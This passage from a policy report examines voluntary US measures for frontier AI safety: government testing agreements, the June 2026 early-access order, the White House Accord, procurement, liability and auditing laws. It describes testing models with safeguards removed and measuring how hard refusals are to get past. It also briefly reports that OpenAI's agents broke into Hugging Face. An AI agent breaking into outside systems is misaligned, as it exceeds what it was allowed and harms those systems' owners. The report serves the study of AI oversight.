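None of the federal bills is law yet, so the US government has to persuade frontier developers to let it test their models and to adopt common safeguards. It can offer expert testing, political approval and its business as a very large customer, and it can create difficulties for a company that declines. Since 2024 it has used testing agreements, a presidential order on early access, an accord signed at the White House and its own purchasing. Courts and insurers may also put pressure on developers.

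### Testing agreements

The 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic covered early access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST also planned to suggest safety improvements with the help of the British institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

In May 2026 NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first memoranda. The figure does not show how many evaluations took place before a release, or whether any delayed one.

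Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none at all. An ordinary model may refuse to write an attack program, so evaluators can't tell whether it could have written a good one. A version without safeguards lets them measure that ability directly. They can then test the normal version to see how much effort it takes to get past its refusals. Testing without safeguards also indicates how much harm a thief could do with a stolen copy, since the thief could try to remove the safeguards too. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

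In return, a company gets tests that it would struggle to arrange itself, because the evaluators can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the benefit as a better ability to find and reduce risks (Alder, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). Microsoft's Natasha Crampton also mentioned public trust in a statement (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK AI Security Institute.

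Some evidence suggests that the tests lead to repairs. In September 2025 NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after American and British evaluators examined their systems. But companies have their own reasons to fix security flaws. It is much less clear whether a company would hold back a profitable model if that were the only way to remove a danger the evaluators had found. The announced terms do not require it to wait, and it would face no fine for ending its agreement. If it did end the agreement, the government would lose early access to its models, and the company would lose outside expertise and some goodwill.

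The agreements also leave the public with little information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The May agreements added three more companies, but not Meta. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms that the centre had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but NIST's announcement does not list the changes.

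Companies may also volunteer partly to influence lawmakers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reports that the first agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important for testing to happen at the national level, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. A developer that already cooperates with federal evaluators can argue that states have less need to regulate it.

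### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not provide for a similar biology benchmark, so a model dangerous only in that field would not be covered.

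A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. If a company planned to release a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027, for example, it would give the government access no earlier than 30 January. Public release could come later. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could comply with its wording by giving the government two days.

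The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft had 90, and the companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made the review mandatory. Altman said that the final version "gets the balance right".

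A participating company may have to answer questions about its model as well as provide the model itself. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attack tests. In return, the company gets closer security cooperation with government agencies and a say in who receives early access. It also takes on a new risk, because a federal system holding such details about several frontier models would be an attractive target for hackers.

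The order sets no penalty for staying out or leaving, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that companies that sit out may face informal pressure as their competitors join. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The administration also required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The supply chain label came before the order, so it was not a punishment for refusing to take part, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that the government can take such measures. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use their role in selecting trusted partners against companies they are in conflict with.

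### Can an unpublished framework work as a standard?

Officials had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By 10 September it had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026).

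Some companies knew more than the public. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of reporting by Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The White House planned to share the criteria for covered models and the method for assessing their cyber abilities only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official added that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The secrecy therefore seems to go beyond protecting classified tests.

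Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, which makes it hard to plan a release. They can follow an unpublished rule if officials explain it in good time, but it is uncertain whether officials will. Companies were still asking for more clarity when the framework was finished.

Without the text, the framework can work as a procedure between the government and the companies taking part, but it cannot serve as a standard for anyone else. A customer cannot tell what it means that a model went through the review, an outside laboratory cannot repeat the test or find a mistake in it, and a foreign standards committee cannot adopt the method. The World Trade Organization's code for standards bodies requires them to publish a standard promptly after adopting it, largely so that companies in other countries can follow it.

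The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, as NIST does with its own testbed. One is that attackers could learn from the tasks which techniques worry the NSA most. Those reasons are much weaker for the rules on access. Without revealing any test tasks, the government could publish how long a review lasts, who may see the model, how agencies protect trade secrets and how a company can dispute a decision.

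The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the secret part as well. At present the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch an error. The proposal would use federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra review would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but the assessors could examine the benchmark before any particular model arrived.

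Openness about the procedure might not be enough to persuade developers outside the United States to cooperate. Ropes & Gray expects their home governments to have security concerns about giving a frontier model to an American intelligence agency. A civilian institute would probably win these developers' cooperation more easily.

### The White House Accord

The next instrument was public and much shorter. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of control:

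- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

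The controls are to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent models from breaking into computer systems. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Much of this is ordinary corporate governance, like the controls banks use for financial risk. It could still be useful at a company where the people who build a model also judge whether it is safe. But the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two signatories could both keep their promise even if they hired different firms and asked them different questions.

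The companies get a public endorsement from the president and, for the time being, a government that prefers self-policing to regulation. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but the accord specifies no penalty for a company that stops keeping them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under ordinary consumer law, so a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could be in trouble. That law would not help if a company announced that it was leaving the accord.

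On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

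The task force gave the accord its first deadlines when it met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls. They committed only to "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

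On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could help if the auditor finds gaps in the company's draft. But the auditor could also start with nothing firm to audit against, and the company could then write requirements it already meets. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened unless companies publish their standards.

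Little is known about monitoring beyond these dates. The companies will carry out all the planned checks themselves or hire auditors to do so, and the reports will go to their own boards. The announced terms do not require a company to publish an audit or send it to the government. The task force can ask in January whether each company has an auditor and internal standards, but to judge their quality it would need evidence that the companies have not publicly promised to provide.

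### Buying power

The government has more influence over companies that want to sell to it, because an agency can refuse to buy a product that fails its tests. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop tests for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI systems and choose which to adopt. It will also help develop guidelines for assessing a system before an agency uses it and tools for measuring the system's performance afterwards. CAISI staff will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

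More than 25 agencies were using the platform by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). If these agencies all relied on the same tests, a developer would have a strong reason to do well in them. It would have to make its system available for testing, but it could then sell to dozens of agencies without a separate evaluation at each one. If it withdrew, it would lose those sales but could still sell to everyone else.

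So far this is an arrangement between two agencies, and the announcements set no minimum score for suppliers. It also mostly concerns whether a system works well and securely in an office. GSA describes the purpose as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. A chatbot could summarise documents accurately and keep them confidential, yet still be able to help someone plan a cyberattack. For purchasing to support a frontier safety standard, agencies would have to require evidence about dangerous capabilities before buying a system, and decide whether that requirement covered only the version they bought or every model the company develops.

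Defence purchasing may become more demanding. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing the AI models it develops or buys. The framework is due by June 2027 and must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The act also requires testing standards for widely available models that intelligence agencies use. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes these rules but questions how much they will achieve unless officials turn broad criteria such as "efficacy" and "safety" into concrete specifications.

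Private buyers may adopt the requirements of a large public buyer. Ropes & Gray gives the example of California's certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state, which could influence what other customers expect. A hospital that cannot evaluate models itself might well ask for the certificate that the state already accepts. But the supply chain label on Anthropic shows that a government can also use its buying power without relying on any agreed test. If companies see exclusion as political, they have less reason to spend money on meeting the published criteria.

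### Negligence and insurance

A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight after an accident. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges and juries often look at what others in the industry do to decide what care was reasonable. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become de facto standards of care. If five developers have their models tested before release and a sixth does not, the victim of an attack carried out with the sixth company's model could readily argue that the company failed to take reasonable care.

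This is a prediction about AI, but American courts have long dealt with the same question in other industries. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings, and few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that common practice was relevant, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

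Under the ruling, an AI developer that ignored a cheap and effective test could be negligent even if its competitors ignored it too. Following every voluntary standard would give a developer helpful evidence but not immunity. A lawyer can easily compare a company's conduct with a published NIST guideline, but not with a framework that the White House keeps private.

The threat of a lawsuit works best against harms that courts deal with regularly and that a company can pay for. It is weaker against a catastrophe, since no company can pay more than it owns. It may also be hard to prove that a company's model caused the harm if an attacker used several models or could have found the same help elsewhere.

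Insurers can act before an accident by charging careful companies less. American fire insurers did this with electrical goods. In the 1890s they backed a testing bureau founded by the engineer William Henry Merrill, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Its safety mark spread widely without a national law requiring it. Insurers knew how much fires cost them and could see which equipment caused the fires.

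Suppose that meeting a standard halves a developer's yearly chance of causing a $100 million loss, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls by $500,000 a year, and the insurer can offer part of that as a discount. Nobody has reliable figures to do this calculation for frontier models. Serious accidents are few, each generation of models is different, and one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of insured customers at once. An insurer that cannot estimate how much meeting the standard reduces its losses has to guess at the discount, exclude the risk or charge everyone a high price. Better safety evaluations would help insurers reward companies that meet a standard, but insurers are unlikely to do the necessary research themselves.

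### What voluntary measures can and cannot do

The strongest argument for voluntary measures is speed. Officials finished the framework under the June order in about 60 days, and the accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing. The first European standard for the AI Act took more than three years. But the comparison overstates the advantage of the American measures, since the accord was quick partly because it left out the difficult content. Six chief executives can agree to hire auditors much faster than they could agree on how an auditor should test a model for help with biological weapons.

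Voluntary arrangements may also encourage candour. A company might show a technical partner things that its lawyers would hide from an inspector with the power to fine it, and developers' willingness to hand over unreleased models without safeguards supports this. But candour can survive a legal duty. American aviation is heavily regulated, yet pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and often avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional. The European Commission's power to demand access dates only from August 2026, so it is also too early to compare it with voluntary access.

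Voluntary arrangements also leave room to revise. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, praised the June order for its "voluntary and phased approach" (TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, 2026). NIST's centre could renegotiate its agreements without waiting for Congress, though a new administration can use the same freedom to drop a subject quietly.

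One objection to voluntary measures is that companies can decline to join. The Congressional Research Service warns that such measures could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if reviews are too short. Careless developers have the most to lose from an outside evaluation, so they are the most likely to refuse one. Joining a scheme also does not cover every danger. OpenAI had had a testing agreement for almost two years when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The announced agreements provide for government tests of models but not for supervision of companies' own experiments.

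The other objection is that nobody can enforce a company's voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the June order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Under the voluntary schemes, officials who found a release dangerous could warn the company, and perhaps the public, but would need separate legal authority to block it.

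OpenAI has moved partly towards this view. On 9 September 2026, three months after Altman praised the voluntary order, the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests. OpenAI signed the White House Accord 20 days after asking Congress for these rules, but the accord covers only some of the requests.

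| What OpenAI asked Congress to require | Nearest commitment in the accord |
|---|---|
| Common protocols for testing and independent assessment | An outside auditor for each company, and meetings to establish standards |
| Stronger cybersecurity | Internal controls on what models can do in cybersecurity |
| Monitoring for misalignment | Internal monitoring of alignment |
| Clear rules for reporting incidents | None |
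| Prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls | None |
| Alignment evaluations as a gate before deployment | None |

The three items with no counterpart would require a company to admit a failure to someone outside the company or to hold back a product. A company that does either on its own may lose customers to a competitor that does neither. A law removes much of that disadvantage by applying to both companies, which is the most plausible reason for a developer to want one.

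OpenAI also has less public-spirited reasons to ask for regulation. Stanciuc remarks that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A developer with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a small rival, and it may prefer rules it helped to write. In the same announcement, OpenAI backed four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. The company calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a baseline that Congress can later adopt nationwide. It had earlier pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed.

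These motives are a reason to read OpenAI's preferred wording closely, especially on who would have to comply and who could assess them. But the underlying problem is still real. OpenAI has taken part in government testing since 2024, so it knows better than most what a company can decline to do under a voluntary agreement.

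## Who checks that a standard is met

The companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but the accord sets no qualifications for them. Older industries handle this with a chain of checks. A manufacturer declares that its product meets a standard, an independent auditor or laboratory checks the claim, an accreditation body checks the auditor, and a government decides whose certificates to accept. Frontier AI has only parts of this chain. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 to build more of it, and members of Congress have proposed a federal version.

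### What each check can miss

Suppose a developer declares that its safeguards stop a chatbot from helping anyone make a nerve agent, but its staff tested them only in English. If customers rely on the declaration alone, the gap goes unnoticed until someone tries another language. Self-declaration is still common because it is cheap and the developer knows its product best. The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems.

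An independent auditor could find the gap by testing the model in Korean, or by asking which languages the developer had tried. An auditor who only confirmed that the developer had followed its own test procedure would miss it. Such an audit could be worse than none, because customers who see an auditor's signature have less reason to test the model themselves.

**Accreditation** is a formal judgement that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial for a particular kind of work. The accreditation body reviews the firm's methods, watches its staff at work and regularly repeats these checks. If the body is lax, one incompetent firm can pass dozens of developers before anyone notices. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, accreditation covers only the tests a laboratory has shown it can do properly. There are hardly any agreed tests for dangerous capabilities,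 so the accreditation of a laboratory that tests frontier AI would cover little.

Finally, a government recognises certain assessors or certificates. EU member states designate outside assessors, known as notified bodies, whose certificates are valid throughout the Union. A mistake at this step has the widest effect, because if a government recognises a scheme that tests for the wrong thing, every model that passes can be sold with official approval, including in other countries that accept the certificate.

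### Certifying a company and testing a model

The most complete existing chain of checks for AI leads to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, an auditing firm. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, had accredited Schellman for this work.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the firms that issue such certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. The standard should make certificates from different firms more comparable, but it does not change what the auditors look for.

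Auditors look at how the organisation runs and whether it follows the procedures that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also chooses among 38 suggested controls and must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

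A certificate is at best indirect evidence about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. In principle, a developer could find that its model helps novices make a pathogen, record the risk, have its managers accept it and keep its certificate. A customer who wants to know whether the model has this capability needs the test result, which the certificate does not contain.

A test result is statistically uncertain and applies only to one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. It provides little evidence about the version the company will release next month, or about whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers.

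A fraud involving breast implants shows the risk of relying on a company's procedures alone. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved its quality system. The manufacturer knew when auditors were coming and hid the silicone before their visits. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. An AI auditor who reads a developer's test reports without running any tests is in much the same position.

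### What the audit laws require

Illinois and California have enacted audit laws that take different approaches, and two related proposals in Congress would go further than either. The table gives the main terms of each, except California's separate law on registering auditors.

| Law or proposal | Who may check | What they check against | Access | What the developer must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
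| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety | The act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Under rules in the act | Publish a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Auditors designated by the state | Methods the auditor proposes when it applies | By agreement with the developer | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Verifiers licensed by the federal testing centre | The developer's framework, and whether it reduces catastrophic risk enough | "Sufficient" access to company materials | Nothing specific |
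| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer's framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | Publish a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low | As above, with unredacted materials | Publish a redacted report and answer its recommendations |

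Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same thresholds for large developers as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

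Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The shift is real, but because the developer writes the framework, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have such standards for collecting evidence and documenting their work, but no standard exists for how much protection against a biological attack is enough.

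The developer can also reject some of the audit's advice. If the report reveals a breach of the act, the attorney general can sue, but Levi and colleagues mention no duty to adopt recommendations that go beyond the act's requirements. The developer's main reason to adopt such a recommendation would be that customers, journalists and state officials can read it, unless the developer has redacted it.

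### California: auditors first, audits later

California has started by creating a way to approve AI auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing these organisations and the procedures for removing them. According to the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and verifiers have no right of access.

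Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated verifiers might test the same model in different ways. However, the agency is supposed to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. When writing the criteria, it must also consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

The law gives companies one reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

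AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give the company they audit a signed report, and the public can report misconduct to the state. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration. The digest lists duties for auditors and the state agency but none for developers, so any duty to admit an auditor or act on a finding would have to come from another law or a contract.

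Legislators softened one of the rules before the bill was signed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the signed version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. The longer ban would have been better protection, because an auditor who hopes to join the company next year may hesitate to embarrass it. But it would also have deterred some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

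The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the registry as premature. Its representative told a committee that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and cause distrust (Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing). The objection has some merit, because a registration number may look like a mark of quality when it mainly shows that the auditor has given the state its details and accepted certain rules. The criteria under SB 813 partly address this problem, since they deal directly with competence and are due a year before the registry.

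### Licensed verifiers in the federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to hire a verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the verifier would judge both whether a developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. The verifier would report to the federal testing centre, which could revoke the verifier's licence. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the draft did not require companies to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

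The two representatives developed part of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. It separates the two jobs. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate. This group covers companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

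The licensed verifier would report at least every six months, and its reports would cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven more days to say whether that was adequate, and the developer would have to pass this opinion on to the government.

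A developer could still answer that it planned to do nothing. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when correction is compulsory. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

The bill's definition of adequacy would be difficult to apply. It treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test, but weighing faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic is closer to a political decision, and the bill would leave much of it to a private firm. The government would have some control because it would approve each verifier's methods before granting a licence.

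The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since a single catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor owns. The threat of losing their licence, rather than of being sued, is meant to keep verifiers careful. The government would have to revoke a firm's licence if models the firm had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This exception would give verifiers good reason to put their doubts in writing.

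### AVERI's levels of assurance

An audit could be a two-week document review or a year of unrestricted access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for telling such audits apart. Its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

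Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period and resembles the best outside testing that developers already allow. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, because danger may come from poor security or internal use as well as from released products. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Level 4 would involve continuous checking reliable enough for governments to base a treaty on. AVERI proposes level 1 as a general baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It does not yet consider levels 3 and 4 feasible.

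The scale is only a proposal, but it would fill a gap in the laws by letting a legislature require a stated level of audit. A company that bought a cheaper audit could not then present it as equivalent. The yearly audits in Illinois seem closest to the lower levels, depending on how much the auditors get to see. AVERI also supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, partly because their behavior is harder to understand. That is a reason to start building auditing firms early and to doubt that an audit designed in 2026 will be adequate in 2028.

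### Are private auditors good enough?

Supporters of private auditors argue that governments cannot do all this work themselves. Private firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly, and competing firms can try different methods. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing firms instead of writing one testing method into law. Fathom has a stake in this debate, since *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names it as the source of that bill. Fathom's argument is still sound, because a test in this field can become obsolete within a year.

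It is less certain that the private capacity exists, because so many of the experts work for the developers. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated a shortage. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client, and congressional auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they could meet demand.

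People have long worried that auditors are influenced by who pays them. A firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, since the developer can hire someone else next year. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both forbid fees that depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious form of influence, paying more for a favorable result, but a firm may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

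Investigators can also depend on companies for help in kind. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This shows that even a respected investigator may be unable to afford a large inquiry without help from the company under investigation, though it doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

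A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

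Illinois's SB 315 already lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. A similar levy could pay for state-assigned auditors, whereas each developer now hires its own. Repeating measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because two laboratories can agree on how to measure soot but often not on how to measure a model's abilities.

Limited access can weaken even an honest audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require its yearly auditors to read documents on its premises, and could restrict copying and note-taking. Developers have good reason to be cautious, since a leaked file might reveal how to get around a safeguard. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputed. Restrictions on licensed verifiers, by contrast, would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifiers' reports would have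 to describe any material limit on what they could see. Readers could then at least tell when a clean result came from a verifier who had little chance to check.

Representative Gottheimer has objected that outside testers lack security clearances, according to MeriTalk. Good drafting can do less about this objection, but private firms can obtain clearances, as defence contractors do. The FRONTIER Act would also let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, so a laboratory with cleared staff could run the tests related to nuclear or biological weapons.

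The verifier would still be responsible for the whole report, and its lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material. A partner without a security clearance could not read the classified results they were certifying. Each verifier would therefore need at least some senior staff with clearances, or the government would have to run the classified tests and take responsibility for the results itself.

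## What a government needs to evaluate AI for itself

A government that wants to test a frontier model itself, without relying on the developer or a hired auditor, needs expert staff, money, computing power, access to the model, classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, freedom to publish, and a way to get its findings to decision-makers. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. For example, evaluators without special access can test only the version any customer can buy, and their warnings have no effect if they don't reach ministers.

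The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the American centre within NIST, were similar at first but very different by the end of 2026. Each government announced its own in November 2023, put it in a civilian department and left it dependent on developers' consent.

| Component | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
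| Money | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Computing power | Priority access to national facilities | The government's largest machines belong to the Energy Department |
| Model access | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release |
| Classified knowledge | Close links with the intelligence agency GCHQ | Works with security agencies but leads only unclassified evaluations |
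| Freedom to publish | Publishes results on named models | Published no model assessments from June to at least November 2026 |
| Route to decisions | Briefs the prime minister directly | Informal reporting to a White House office since autumn 2026 |

### Staff, money and machines

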